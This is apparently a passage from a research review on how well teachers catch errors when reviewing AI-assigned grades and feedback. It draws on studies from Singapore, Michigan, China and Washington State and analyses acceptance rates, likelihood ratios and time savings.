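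The study therefore compares two ways of explaining a grade to teachers who could override it. No group had to accept the AI grades or mark everything alone.

### Acceptance and the confidence label

Teachers accepted more AI grades when they saw the steps, and more when the label was High.

| Reason shown | High confidence | Low confidence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
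| Summary | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.35 |

These rates cover all the answers, so an answer a teacher marked herself counts as a grade she didn't accept. Steps raised acceptance, as Uma and colleagues had predicted. They had also predicted that the label would make a bigger difference with steps than with summaries, and they consider this supported "by a small margin". The difference was 0.36 with steps and 0.35 with summaries. Each block had only three answers with a Low label, so one teacher changing her mind about one of them would be enough to reverse the result.

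It is also unclear how much of the drop in acceptance came from the label itself. The paper describes the answers as balanced for confidence and accuracy, but the appendix lists a very uneven mix of 16 answers, presumably the make-up of each block. Eleven of the 13 grades labelled High were right, but only one of the three labelled Low was. A teacher who ignored the label and looked only at the student's work would therefore also have accepted a smaller share of the Low grades.

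A rough calculation suggests that this could explain most of the drop. When teachers saw steps and a High label, they accepted 95% of right grades and 43% of wrong ones. If they had done the same whatever the label, they would have accepted about 87% of the High grades and 60% of the Low ones, a drop of 27 percentage points. The actual drop was 36. For summaries, the same calculation gives a drop of 26 points, compared with an actual drop of 35. The label may well have influenced teachers, but probably by much less than the full drop in acceptance.

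### Right grades kept and wrong grades missed

The next table gives the teachers' sensitivity (the share of wrong grades they changed) and specificity (the share of right grades they kept). It also gives the likelihood ratio (LR) of overriding a grade and of keeping one. The LR is the number by which that decision multiplies the odds that the grade is wrong, so a lower LR is better for kept grades.

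| Reason shown | Label | Sensitivity | Specificity | LR of an override | LR of keeping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | High | 57% | 95% | 12.14 | 0.45 |
| Steps | Low | 62% | 86% | 4.58 | 0.40 |
| Summary | High | 64% | 87% | 4.97 | 0.41 |
| Summary | Low | 69% | 64% | 1.94 | 0.48 |

The paper contains two reporting errors. Both likelihood ratios in the second row imply a sensitivity of about 65%, not 62%. The text also reverses the two specificities for summaries; the likelihood ratios match the specificities in the table.

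In all four conditions, the teachers changed more than half of the wrong grades, and they changed wrong grades more often than right ones. But they also approved 31% to 43% of the wrong grades, even though they knew the system made mistakes and had agreed to take part in a study of it. A teacher's approval cut the odds that a grade was wrong by only a little more than half. Among the grades labelled High, about 15% were wrong before review, and about 8% of those that teachers approved with steps were still wrong.

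Uma and colleagues correctly conclude that steps make teachers' overrides more informative, because the LR is much higher than with summaries. But with a High label, steps reduced the share of wrong grades that teachers changed from 64% to 57%, as well as the share of right grades they changed from 13% to 5%. The simplest explanation is that steps made teachers more willing to accept grades, right or wrong. A teacher who overrides less often will usually save her overrides for the clearest mistakes, which raises the LR even if she is no better at spotting errors.

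Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, found a similar pattern outside teaching. They asked high school graduates to judge AI answers to hard mathematics and science problems, half of which were wrong. People who saw the model's full reasoning accepted 76.0% of the right answers, compared with 64.6% for people who saw a summary. But they were no better at rejecting wrong answers. The reported accuracy implies that they rejected about 45% of them, compared with 48% for people who saw the summary. The longer explanation had a similar effect on these participants and the Singapore teachers, even though most of the participants couldn't have solved the problems themselves and the teachers could have marked every answer.

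The Singapore percentages are less precise than they look. The paper doesn't give the counts behind them, but if each block contained two wrong grades labelled High, the fourteen teachers made at most 28 decisions about such grades under each format. The sensitivities would then be 16 out of 28 (57%) for steps and 18 out of 28 (64%) for summaries, a difference of two decisions. Even if all 28 decisions were independent, the true figure for steps could plausibly lie between 39% and 73%. The specificities for Low grades, which match 12 out of 14 and 9 out of 14, are less certain still because each block had only one right grade labelled Low. The specificities for High grades rest on up to 154 decisions each, so the finding that steps protect right grades is firmer.

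All these measures cover only the AI grades that a teacher chose to open. If she marked an answer herself because she expected the AI to get it wrong, the AI couldn't mislead her, but the sensitivity figure leaves out that good judgement. The percentages describe how well teachers reviewed AI grades, and may understate how well teachers and the AI worked together.

For comparison, in *EduPanel*, a study from Taiwan, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked twelve people with teaching experience to rate teaching videos, then showed them an AI's scores, some of them deliberately wrong. The raters clearly disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct scores, an LR of 4.4, which is close to the Singapore figure for summaries with a High label. They caught 55% of errors that were four points out on a five-point scale, but only 29% of those that were two points out. TC-MAG is usually wrong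 by a single mark, so its mistakes may be among the harder ones to notice. The raters also recorded their disagreement only as a rating, and they seldom changed their own scores after seeing the AI's.

### The break-even rule on real figures

Review reduces the number of wrong grades only if the AI's error rate is above the break-even point, 1/(1 + LR), which "What it means to check an AI grade, and how good checking is measured" derives. For the Singapore teachers it comes to about:

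- 8% with steps and a High label
- 18% with steps and a Low label
- 17% with summaries and a High label
- 34% with summaries and a Low label

A quarter of the AI grades in the study were wrong, so a teacher who accepted everything would have ended up with 75% right. If every override of a wrong grade corrected it, the teachers' review would have raised this to about 86% with steps and 80% with summaries. The gain with summaries came entirely from the grades labelled Low. Among those labelled High, 15% were wrong, below the break-even point of 17%, and the teachers made slightly more right grades wrong than they corrected.

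TC-MAG makes far fewer mistakes in ordinary use than in this selection of answers. Its average error rate across the four sizes of question was about 10%. The table below combines its error rate for each size with the teachers' sensitivity and specificity for grades labelled High. The last column shows how often Geniebook's teachers were wrong when they marked the same 2,000 answers as part of their normal work.

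| Marks available | AI grades returned unread | After review with steps | After review with summaries | Teachers without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 56 | 134 | 26 |
| 2 | 70 | 77 | 146 | 78 |
| 3 | 136 | 102 | 161 | 162 |
| 4 | 160 | 111 | 167 | 278 |

*Wrong grades per 1,000. The columns for review are calculations, not results of the study.*

On these figures, review with steps removes many errors from three-mark and four-mark questions, doesn't help with two-mark questions, and more than triples the errors on one-mark questions. Review with summaries makes the grades worse for questions of every mark value. On four-mark questions, however, even review with summaries produces much better grades than teachers marking without AI.

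The calculation probably understates the value of reviewing the easiest questions. It assumes that teachers change 5% of right grades to wrong ones whatever the question is worth, but they would surely change fewer when the student has only written a single number. In other ways it overstates the value of review. Grades labelled High should contain fewer errors than average, so teachers would have fewer to find. The study also recorded only whether a teacher changed a wrong grade, not whether her new grade was right. On a one-mark question the new grade has to be right, but on a four-mark question she can easily replace one wrong grade with another.

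The figures for teachers without AI also need some caution. On four-mark questions, these teachers gave some credit to 60% of the answers that deserved none. Uma and colleagues suggest this may come from a mismatch over the rubric. If the teachers were applying a slightly different standard, some of their 278 errors are disagreements about the marking scheme. The sample also had equal numbers of answers at each score, so it contained more four-mark answers deserving no marks than a typical class might produce.

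A more accurate grader would make the problem worse. If an AI is wrong 3% of the time, a teacher's overrides need an LR above 32 to reduce errors, nearly three times the best figure in this study. A teacher who catches 57% of the mistakes would have to change fewer than 2% of the right grades. Graders may already be getting close to this accuracy on some kinds of work. o3 was a strong model when the team built TC-MAG, but much better ones have since replaced it. *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark* (Fox et al., 2026) tested models on work from the exams that most pupils in England take at 16, including English essays and handwritten mathematics. The models agreed with examiners about as closely as examiners agreed with each other, and model size made little difference.

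However, the teachers' sensitivity and specificity might change with a better grader. The Singapore study can't show how much, because every teacher saw the same mix of right and wrong grades.

It would also help to know how often TC-MAG's High and Low grades are wrong in ordinary use, but the paper reports accuracy for each size of question, not for each label. If most Low grades were wrong, as they were in the study, teachers should review them. If most High grades were right, a school might do better to leave those alone, an approach discussed in "Checking only some grades: confidence labels and spot checks".

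### How the teachers explained their decisions

The researchers asked the teachers to think aloud during the main task and recorded what they said alongside their clicks. According to the appendix, the teachers were told to "verbalize what you are noticing about the rubric, explanation steps, and confidence". This instruction may have made them look at those three things more carefully than they would when marking a pile of homework at home.

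The paper does not analyse these recordings separately. It lightly paraphrases its quotations, which come from interviews after the task. They show how teachers explained their decisions afterwards, and people often describe their habits as more orderly than they are. The workshop with five teachers provides a different kind of evidence, because those teachers thought aloud while marking without any AI.

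In the interviews, teachers said they first read the question and the student's answer to judge whether it would be quick to mark. If it was, they accepted the AI grade when the label was High. When the label was Low, they marked the answer themselves because that took less time than reading an explanation. If the student had used an unusual method, some preferred to mark the answer themselves whatever the label, since they expected the AI to handle only answers that resembled the model solution. One called it "basically a robot marking based on the given solution".

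The timings partly support this account. Marking alone was the fastest option on questions worth one or two marks and the slowest on those worth four, although teachers may have picked the easiest answers to mark alone. On longer questions, opening the AI grade and then overturning it took 15 to 20 seconds more when the grade came with a summary than when it came with steps, presumably because a teacher who disagreed with a summary had to work through the student's answer from the beginning.

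This way of working is sensible when time is short, but it leads teachers to consider the effort of checking more than the risk of a mistake. Answers that look easy and carry a High label get the least scrutiny, so a wrong grade on one of them is likely to go unnoticed.

Teachers also valued the steps because they might have to defend a grade later. "If a parent appeals, I can point exactly where the mark came from," one said. Without the steps, she would have to mark the answer again. The guideline extracts were useful too. One teacher had misremembered a rule about units because the guidelines had recently changed, and she realized her mistake when she read the extract. In that case, the AI improved the teacher's marking, which sensitivity and specificity don't directly measure.

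But a grade that is easy to defend can still be wrong. One teacher said she accepted grades with steps because the AI was using the correct rubric and guideline, "so it seems like its mark should be correct". When the AI gave summaries instead, teachers said they couldn't see why it had awarded the marks, so they went back to the student's work. Uma and colleagues read these comments as a sign of over-reliance on the steps. There was already a hint of this in a survey before the task, where the statement teachers agreed with most, at 6.36 out of 7 on average, was that they would accept an AI grade if it followed the correct rubric.

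But the rubric was the most common source of TC-MAG's errors. Of the wrong grades the team examined, 37% came from a rubric that attached marks to the wrong steps, usually because the question had several answers or more steps than marks. Another 26% came from gaps in the guidelines. In these cases, a teacher who checks only whether the AI followed its own rubric will find that it did. Comparing the grades from the two marking prompts won't reveal the mistake either, because both prompts use the same rubric. She would have to check whether the rubric fits the question, and a neat list of steps gives her little reason to do that.

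A faulty rubric is easy to overlook. In the paper's own savings example, the rubric gives 3,750 as the required value for both of the first two steps, but the explanation above it correctly uses 2,300 for the second. This may be a slip in preparing the figure, and it doesn't affect the grade.

Teachers were divided about the confidence label. One treated Low as a "red flag" and assumed the AI had made a mistake. Another doubted the High label, asking, "If your AI isn't 100% accurate, how is its confidence accurate?" Research on other AI graders gives conflicting answers. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) reports that three models gave almost the same confidence score to every assignment, and that two of them made slightly larger errors when their confidence scores were higher. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) found that asking a model how confident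 it was worked better than the alternatives tested, though the scores clustered near the top of the scale. TC-MAG's label comes from a separate prompt that checks the earlier steps, so neither result shows how reliable it is.

### Trusting summaries, relying on steps

After the task, the teachers said they trusted the summaries slightly more and found them easier to understand, even though they had accepted more grades when shown steps. The paper doesn't report these ratings. Teachers rated the overall workload at about 3.3 out of 10 for both formats. They found the steps more mentally demanding (5.86 against 4.86) but felt they had marked more successfully with them. They probably had, at least for the answers in the study, where they wrongly changed fewer correct grades with steps and missed only a few more wrong ones.

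These teachers had much more positive attitudes than the Greek teachers. Before the task, they averaged 6.00 out of 7 for comfort with leaving routine marking to an AI if they could check the exceptions, and 6.21 for trust in the developers of such systems. They took part during their normal duties as employees of a company that stood to gain from automated marking. The researchers encouraged criticism and assured them that their answers wouldn't affect their jobs, but some politeness about an employer's product would be natural, and it could have affected both the survey answers and the acceptance rates.

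Their marking task was also unusually well suited to review, because primary mathematics has definite answers and these teachers had years of practice with detailed guidelines. A teacher checking an AI's essay grade has much less to compare it with.

The gap between trust and reliance matters when choosing how grading software should explain its grades. If Geniebook had only asked these teachers which format they trusted, it would have chosen summaries, even though they changed correct grades more than twice as often when using them.

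## Essay markers who judge first and see the AI's judgement second

In a study from the autumn of 2024, five teaching assistants at the University of Michigan marked essays first and then compared their judgements with the AI's (Lu, Mahesh and colleagues, 2025, *Exploring LLM-Generated Feedback for Economics Essays*). The Greek teachers, by contrast, saw the suggested grade before they entered their own, and the Singapore teachers, in their main task, either marked an answer alone or opened the AI grade. Most of the Michigan assistants found that they had missed things, and they also found many mistakes in the AI's judgements.

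### How the sessions worked

The assistants worked on an introductory economics course with frequent short essays. In one assignment, students had to find a market failure in the news and analyse it. The rubrics were detailed because the essays tested students' understanding of economic ideas more than their writing.

The assistants first graded the essays as they normally would. The researchers then ran a random selection of those essays through an AI system and gave them back with the AI's comments in the margin of a Word document. Over four assignments and 20 one-hour sessions, the assistants thought aloud as they compared the AI's feedback with their own and said whether they would have used it.

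The system, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, dealt with one rubric item at a time, in three steps:

1. It picked out the sentences in the essay that bore on the item.
2. It judged whether the essay met the item.
3. It wrote a comment, which praised the student if the essay met the item and otherwise asked a guiding question without giving the answer away.

For example, one item required students to explain that a negative externality, such as factory pollution, affects outsiders who never agreed to it. One student wrote only that society bears the costs. The AI's comment was a question about how the effect might differ if those people had chosen to take part in the market.

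Each comment in the document showed the rubric item, the AI's judgement, its feedback and a stock comment the instructors had written for earlier classes. The software also highlighted the sentences from the first step, so an assistant who disagreed could see which part of the essay the judgement was based on. Several assistants said this made mistakes easy to spot. The AI gave a list of yes-or-no judgements, each easier to check than a single mark for a whole essay.

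### What the assistants had missed, and what the AI got wrong

The assistants sided with the AI most clearly when it pointed to something they had overlooked. "I'm like, Wow, I feel like I'm not catching a lot of things," one said after reading the comments on several students' essays. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, gives more detail on what are evidently the same sessions. Two assistants had missed students' mistakes, and two others had missed evidence that a student had met a rubric item, so four of the five recognised at least one error of their own in marking they had done without the AI.

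They also preferred many of the AI's comments to their own, though that is different from agreeing with its grades. One assistant had corrected a student by writing that fish is a "rival" good, meaning that one person's consumption leaves less for others. The assistant preferred the AI's version, which explained why this is true of tuna.

They rejected the AI's judgement for several reasons. It often got technical terms wrong when the rubric didn't define them. It couldn't reliably distinguish "demand", the relationship between price and how much people want to buy, from "quantity demanded", the amount they want at a particular price. It was also sometimes too literal, and marked some students wrong for expressing the right idea in different words from the rubric. In other cases it was too lenient. When a student wrote that a policy created a binding minimum wage, the AI accepted this, but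 the assistant also wanted an explanation of how a binding minimum differs from a non-binding one.

Other objections depended on knowing the course. Some students chose animals or the environment as the third party harmed by an externality, so it was pointless to require them to explain why the third party had no say in the market. One assistant let students skip a step because she thought they could do it by that stage of the semester.

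Lu and colleagues don't report how often the assistants accepted or rejected the AI's judgements, and there was no reference mark. Some rejections were probably differences of opinion. For an item that required "a thoughtful and well-reasoned solution", one assistant expected a full explanation of why the solution would work, while another only expected the student to name a suitable one. A third accepted "alternatives" in place of "substitutes" in one session but took off points for it in another. An AI judgement that an assistant overrode could therefore have been right by a colleague's standard, or by the assistant's own standard in another session.

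The errors they admitted to are more convincing, since people have little reason to invent mistakes in their own work. But some of these admissions may have been deference to the AI. An assistant who reads a fluent explanation of what a student left out might decide that her own first judgement was careless when it was reasonable.

### What judging first protects

Judging first keeps the AI from anchoring a marker's original grade, but the AI can still influence any revision. Suppose the biology teacher gives the seedling answer 3 out of 4 and then sees that the AI gave it 2. She might reread the answer and keep the 3, or she might settle on 2.5 because the two marks seem equally plausible. Her revised mark can be written as

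revised mark = (1 − w) × her first mark + w × AI grade,

where w is the weight she gives to the AI. In this case w is 0.5. If 3 was the right mark, the AI has pulled her away from it, just as it might have if she had seen the 2 at the start. Her own first mark can pull on her too, since she may defend a 3 that she should have changed.

Moving towards the AI isn't necessarily a mistake, however. Suppose that her errors and the AI's are equally large on average, neither is consistently harsh or lenient, and the two sets of errors have a correlation of ρ. If she averages the marks, the expected squared error is

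(1 + ρ)/2 × the squared error of either one alone.

Averaging the two marks halves the squared error when the marker's and the AI's errors are unrelated (ρ = 0), but doesn't reduce it when the marker and the AI always make the same errors (ρ = 1). Seeing the AI grade first makes a marker more likely to repeat the AI's errors, which raises ρ and makes her opinion less useful as a check. If she judges first, she forms her opinion before the AI's can influence it. This also leaves a record of both marks, so a school can find out how often its teachers change their minds and in which direction.

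Almost all the assistants said they would want to read the essay and make their own judgement before looking at the AI's. One worried about relying on the AI too much, and another found it distracting to read its comments halfway through an essay. But they also expected the highlighted sentences to save time by showing them where to look. One thought this would be quicker than reading the essay carefully twice, though the same assistant worried about overlooking sentences the AI hadn't highlighted. It is hard to get the full benefit of both judging first and using the highlights, because the highlights save the most time for someone who hasn't yet read the whole essay, and that person would see some of the AI's judgement before making their own.

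### When the suggestions arrive during marking

The researchers tested a live version of the system, called FeedbackWriter, between January and April 2025 in a course with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants. They randomly assigned the teaching assistants to mark the first assignment either with AI suggestions or with a similar interface that had none, then swapped the conditions for the second assignment. Comment boxes started empty to discourage over-reliance, but each rubric item showed the AI's judgement, which a teaching assistant could reverse by clicking a checkbox.

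In interviews, the assistants again said that they made their own judgement first and used the AI's as a second opinion. The software didn't require this, and one assistant's explanation of why she preferred a strict AI casts some doubt on their account. "If it said it was good when it wasn't, I might skip over something," she said. She couldn't skip over an item in this way if she had already judged it, so she seems to have used the AI's judgement, at least sometimes, to decide where to look harder. If others did the same, the AI's undeserved approvals were the errors most likely to get through.

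In the logs, the assistants kept 88.7% of the AI's judgements and changed 11.3%. Lu and colleagues treat this agreement as evidence that the AI judges essays well, but it is weak evidence if the assistants had seen the AI's judgements before reaching their own. Their comparison with an outside expert, who judged 60 essays on 35 rubric items each, is more useful. The AI agreed with 84.6% of the expert's judgements, so by this standard it was wrong 15.4% of the time.

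If the AI was wrong equally often in the essays that the assistants marked with it, they caught at most 11.3 ÷ 15.4, or about 73%, of its wrong judgements, even if every change they made corrected a mistake. The true figure is probably lower, since some changes would have been mistaken. The paper also reports an average of 2.83 changes per essay, about 8% of the items, which would lower the maximum to roughly half. This calculation treats a single expert's judgements as correct, though, and the assistants might have sided with the AI in some cases where she disagreed with it.

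Changes per essay also fell, from more than four on the first assignment to fewer than one on the second. The researchers attribute this to clearer rubrics for the second assignment. Growing complacency is an unlikely explanation because the two groups swapped between assignments, so the assistants who used the AI on the second hadn't used it on the first. But those assistants may have been less critical to begin with, and the paper doesn't give the AI's accuracy for each assignment separately.

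When the assistants used the AI, their scores varied less from one marker to another. Students may well find that fairer, but it doesn't show that the scores were more accurate, because markers who follow the same AI will agree even where it is wrong.

The evidence that the feedback helped students revise is stronger. In a randomised trial, students who received AI-assisted feedback scored about five percentage points higher on their final drafts, after accounting for the quality of their first drafts. This is a meaningful gain, equal to half a standard deviation, but the researchers scored the drafts with the same kind of GPT-4o pipeline that had produced the suggestions. A student could therefore earn credit for adding a phrase the AI had suggested, even if it didn't improve the essay. On a later test, marked by people who didn't know which feedback each student had received, the two groups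 did about equally well.

### What novice and expert markers gained

An earlier experiment in China required the order that the Michigan assistants said they preferred, and measured the grades. Xiao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring*, gave 50 English essays by high school students to ten trainee teachers with no grading experience and five experienced English teachers. The trainees and teachers first marked the essays alone, then saw the AI's scores, its confidence in them and its explanations, and could revise their marks.

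The researchers measured agreement with the reference marks by quadratic weighted kappa, a standard statistic in essay scoring. It equals

1 − (average squared gap between the two sets of marks) ÷ (average squared gap expected by chance).

Perfect agreement scores 1, and agreement no better than chance scores 0. The gaps between marks are squared, so one four-mark gap counts as much as sixteen one-mark gaps.

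| | Marking alone | After seeing the AI's output |
|---|---|---|
| Ten novices | 0.526 | 0.661 |
| Five experts | 0.712 | 0.773 |
| AI alone | 0.730 | |

The novices improved greatly, and by a statistically significant amount. Xiao and colleagues say that the AI raised them to expert level, because their revised marks did not differ significantly from those of experts working alone (p = 0.27). With only fifteen people, though, a real difference could easily go undetected. On average, the novices would have agreed better with the reference marks if they had copied the AI's scores. By that measure, they relied on the AI too little rather than becoming complacent.

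With the AI's help, the experts did better than either they or the AI had done alone, which makes their result the more interesting one for schools. This would be expected if the experts and the AI were similarly accurate but made different errors. However, the experts' improvement over their own first marks was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). The published p-values match a test that treats the marks given before and after seeing the AI's judgement as if they came from different people. Comparing each expert's first and second marks would have suited such a small sample better, and could have made the result stronger or weaker.

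Also, no group marked the essays twice without AI. A novice who has read 50 essays has a better sense of what a typical one looks like, so she might improve some of her marks on a second pass without any help. That would account for part of the gain, though probably not all.

The team had trained the AI on thousands of essays from the same school exams, marked by experienced teachers, so it had learned the standard the researchers then used to judge everyone. A general chatbot wouldn't have this advantage. A novice who moved towards the AI's scores was moving towards the way those teachers mark. This is a good use for AI where an exam board has such data, but a teacher who sets a new essay question doesn't have thousands of marked answers to it.

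The experts rated the confidence scores 4.8 out of 5 for helpfulness. On essays where the AI's confidence scores were low, both groups' marks agreed more closely with the reference marks than the AI's did. "Checking only some grades: confidence labels and spot checks" covers whether schools can use such scores to decide what teachers check.

Xiao and colleagues call the experiment a pilot and don't establish when unreliable AI feedback misleads markers. They don't report how often markers replaced a good mark with a worse one, so readers can't calculate the sensitivity and specificity that the Singapore study measured. FeedbackWriter is a larger and more recent test of AI help with essays, but it isn't a replication because it neither required the assistants to mark independently nor compared their grades with a reference.

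### The price of marking first

Marking is slow, so teachers have good reason to want help. Education Week (2017) described a California teacher with more than 180 students who could spend more than 60 hours grading one assignment, or about 20 minutes per essay. EssayGrader's *AI Grader for Teachers* advertises an 80% cut in grading time, which would reduce her marking to about 12 hours, or four minutes per essay.

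She couldn't get close to that if she judged every essay first, because the AI could then save her time only on writing comments, and she would also have to compare its judgements with her own. She would come out ahead only if

time saved on comments > time spent comparing judgements.

The expert in the Michigan study took more than 13 hours to judge 60 essays, or about 13 minutes each, without writing feedback. If judging took the California teacher 13 of her 20 minutes, she could save at most the other seven, or 35%, and only if the AI wrote every comment and she spent no time checking the comments or settling disagreements. Her students were younger and her rubric was probably shorter, so she may have judged faster. But to save 80%, she would have to read and judge each essay in under four minutes.

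Commenting is still a sensible place to try to save time. One of the Michigan assistants said that writing comments took most of the time, and several found it hard to write a question that guides a student without revealing the answer. But in the FeedbackWriter trial, grading took about as long with the AI as without it, because the assistants wrote more, an average of 286 words per essay compared with 157, and also checked the AI's suggestions one by one. A university might be happy with fuller feedback for the same hours of work, but a school that bought the software to reduce teachers' workload would be disappointed.

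The assistants' impressions were a poor guide to the time they spent. All of them said the AI's suggestions saved time, and one said that grading was "much quicker with the AI". The experts in China also reported that the AI made them faster, but they had marked every essay alone before seeing its output, so it could only add to their total time. They may have meant that the second pass was quick, or that they expected to save time in ordinary use.

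Using AI can reduce human marking where two people already mark each piece of work. In a widely used set of American school essays, two people scored each essay independently. If their scores were close, the final mark was the sum of the two, and if not, an expert decided it. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) replaced one of the two markers with GPT-4 and added its score to the remaining person's, which halved the human marking. The person doesn't revise their mark after seeing GPT-4's, but GPT-4 still affects the result because its score counts for as much as theirs.

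Keeping the scores separate also makes a bad AI easier to detect. When Xiao and colleagues gave GPT-4 the rubric for the same group of essays, but no marked examples, its agreement with the human scores was 0.07, barely above chance. Current models are much better, but they can still mark a particular question or rubric badly. With two independent marks, an AI as bad as GPT-4 was in that test would send many essays to the adjudicator, and someone would notice. If markers had seen its scores first and drifted towards them, there would be fewer large disagreements, and the problem would be harder to spot.

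A classroom teacher usually has no second marker for the AI to replace. If she judges every essay before seeing the AI's grade, she gains a second opinion but loses most of the time she hoped to save. She could do this for only a sample of essays, to see how often she and the AI disagree before she decides how to handle the rest. Experiments covered in "How wrong AI suggestions change human judgement: experiments outside schools" help to show whether people resist bad suggestions better when they have to decide before seeing them.

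## What teachers say after using AI grading in their own classrooms

Most of the teachers in the experiments so far marked work by students they would never meet. Teachers grading their own students know who wrote each answer and may have to explain the grade to that student. Those who have used AI grading in their own classrooms mostly say they check its grades, and they give good reasons for checking. But we can't tell from their accounts how many wrong grades they catch.

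### Seven weeks in Washington State

In *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025) report on 21 teachers in Washington State who tried an online platform called Colleague AI for seven weeks. The teachers came from four public school districts and one independent school. Two of those weeks focused on grading, and 19 teachers used the grading feature with their classes, in subjects from programming to Spanish.

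The teacher set a task and could ask the AI to draft a rubric for her to edit. When students handed in their work, the AI scored it and wrote comments. The teacher reviewed these and returned her own feedback and grade. She could also let students see the AI's feedback immediately, so that they could revise and resubmit. In that case, the feedback was returned automatically, and students could read it before she had checked it.

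The researchers collected surveys, group discussions, interviews and the platform's logs, but didn't observe lessons. Thirteen of the 19 teachers returned the survey on grading.

Two of the seven authors worked for a company called Hensun Innovation, which also received one of the grants that funded the research. *AI as a Teaching Partner* (2025), a longer report on the pilot by Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, lists their affiliation as Colleague AI. The paid teachers in the pilot also helped design the product by suggesting improvements. A company has little reason to exaggerate complaints about its own scores, so the criticism in the study is fairly believable. The finding that teachers stayed in charge deserves more caution, because schools want that reassurance before they buy.

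The pilot also required about five to ten hours a week from each participant. Four of the 25 teachers recruited dropped out at the start for lack of time, and the analysis excludes them. Teachers with little time are probably the most tempted to approve AI grades without checking them, so the study may have lost some of the teachers most relevant to studying complacency.

### Better comments than scores

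Teachers generally preferred the AI's written comments to its scores. A marine biology teacher found the comments "fairly accurate" but the scores inconsistent. The AI had marked some students out of 20 and others out of 10, although the assessment was worth 10 points. An engineering teacher complained that the AI took off points for things that weren't in the rubric. Many teachers treated the comments as a useful first draft and, according to Liu and colleagues, often disregarded or adjusted the scores.

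It is hard to tell how many teachers felt this way, because the published survey results cover the rubrics and comments but not the scores. Tian and colleagues sorted the teachers' remarks by topic and counted only two about inconsistent grading, 12 about the usefulness of the feedback, and 29 about difficulties setting up an assessment. Some complaints about scores may have ended up under other headings.

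In the survey, 57% of teachers called the comments clear and useful to students, teachers or both, while 24% found them vague or unhelpful and 18% found them incorrect or misleading. The survey had 13 respondents, so each teacher accounts for almost eight percentage points.

Preferring the AI's comments to its scores makes sense when students are going to revise their work, but it can lead teachers to repeat the AI's scoring errors. Suppose the biology teacher ignores the AI's 2 out of 4 for the seedling answer and reads only its comment, which points out that the student doesn't mention respiration. If she bases her own mark on that comment, she may well give the same mistaken 2.

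The scoring errors that teachers described were also easy to notice, such as a mark out of 20 on a ten-point test. A teacher could correct every error of that kind and still miss a 2 given to an answer that deserves a 3, which can't be spotted without reading the answer.

This may partly explain why trust varied by subject. Liu and colleagues found that mathematics and computer science teachers trusted the AI's assessments least, while English and Spanish teachers were the most positive. The AI may have marked mathematics less accurately, but a mathematics teacher can also quickly see that a correct solution has lost a mark, while an English teacher may attribute an odd essay score to a difference of opinion.

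Teachers were more positive about Project Topeka, an older essay scorer. Almost all who used it between 2020 and 2022 agreed with the scores it gave their students' argumentative essays, according to EdSurge's *Expertise as Elaboration* (2023). The scores may have been good, or teachers may have found it easy to agree with a plausible score after seeing it.

### Why teachers check

Teachers said they checked the AI's feedback partly to make sure it fitted what they had taught. The engineering teacher said the AI applied standards "outside of the students' current skill level". A teacher interviewed by Education Week (2025) always looks over the AI's comments before students get them, and tailors them to "the kid that I know". A rubric doesn't record what was taught in class or describe the child, so the teacher has something to add even when the AI has applied the rubric perfectly.

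Students also gave teachers reasons to check. An English teacher's students asked whether their grades were accurate, because the comments were so positive and the scores so low. A science teacher asked students whether the AI could grade all their work, and they all said no. They wanted their teacher to see their jokes and emotions, though this teacher thought the AI gave better feedback. To satisfy these students, a teacher has to read their work, which is also how a teacher would find a wrong grade. But a teacher who rechecks grades only when students ask will miss most of those that are too high, since few students complain about them.

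Other teachers felt responsible for the grade. An engineering teacher compared the AI to a new teaching assistant who makes a helpful first pass, but added, "I still review and make final grading decisions." Some of the Singapore teachers similarly wanted to be able to defend a mark to parents.

However, a teacher can make feedback feel like her own without checking it. One English teacher in the Washington pilot pasted the AI's feedback into an AI chat and asked for a paragraph "in teacher voice". The student would get a comment that sounded like the teacher's, but the rewriting didn't check whether the comment was right. Software that logs edits might count the rewrite as a human correction.

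Teachers also worried about wasted time. A mathematics teacher called the time saved "great", but only if the comments matched what the teacher would have written, because otherwise the work had to be redone. Teachers therefore have good reason to want accurate feedback, but a busy teacher also has a reason not to check too closely, since every problem she finds adds to her work.

In *‘They want You to Read Their Work’*, Doyle, Nash and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 teachers in England about a demonstration tool that commented on younger pupils' writing. The teachers hadn't used it in their classrooms, and four hadn't opened it before the interview, so their answers are predictions. One expected to end up reading the essays anyway to check the AI. Another, who taught more than 120 pupils in one year group, foresaw becoming too reliant on it "if I had really positive experiences at the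 beginning". A teacher could easily start the school year rereading everything and be rereading almost nothing by March.

AI seems to save time in some settings. *AI-augmented judgement in teacher performance assessment* (Ersozlu, Ledger and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI reduced marking time and perceived workload for people assessing trainee teachers. The assessors could accept, adapt or override its suggestions. But the time saved doesn't show whether they finished sooner because the AI did part of the work well or because they checked less.

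Some teachers want AI to check their grading. In *After teaching for 30 years, Jen Roberts has found an unlikely ally* (Béchard, 2026), Roberts describes AI scoring as a way to treat students consistently. She says teachers start a grading session firm, loosen up by the tenth essay and are "tired and grouchy at the end". An AI that doesn't get tired could help. But if a teacher believes the AI grades more consistently than she does, she also has a reason to accept its grade over her own, even when it is wrong.

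### A teacher who removed automatic return

Steven Swanson, an engineering teacher, saw a case for reviewing AI grades even if the AI made no mistakes. In 2024, he came back from two days of field trips to about 450 ungraded assignments. He could have marked them credit or no credit, but then nobody would have told students if they were practising something wrongly. In *I Built an AI Grading Tool*, published on the education news site EdSurge, Swanson (2026) explains that he built software to grade the work against his rubrics and instructions. He eventually let it return grades and comments to students by itself, even for late work.

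Then a student told Swanson that an encouraging comment had meant a lot and had motivated them to redo the assignment. Swanson hadn't written the comment or even seen it. In April 2026, he removed automatic return.

The comment was accurate, but it bothered Swanson that the student believed his teacher had encouraged him when his teacher hadn't been involved. A better AI wouldn't fix this. Swanson would presumably still want to review the work of a grader below the break-even point, because he thinks a student is owed a judgement made by a person. Someone who cares only about the number of wrong grades would disagree, and measuring accuracy wouldn't settle the argument.

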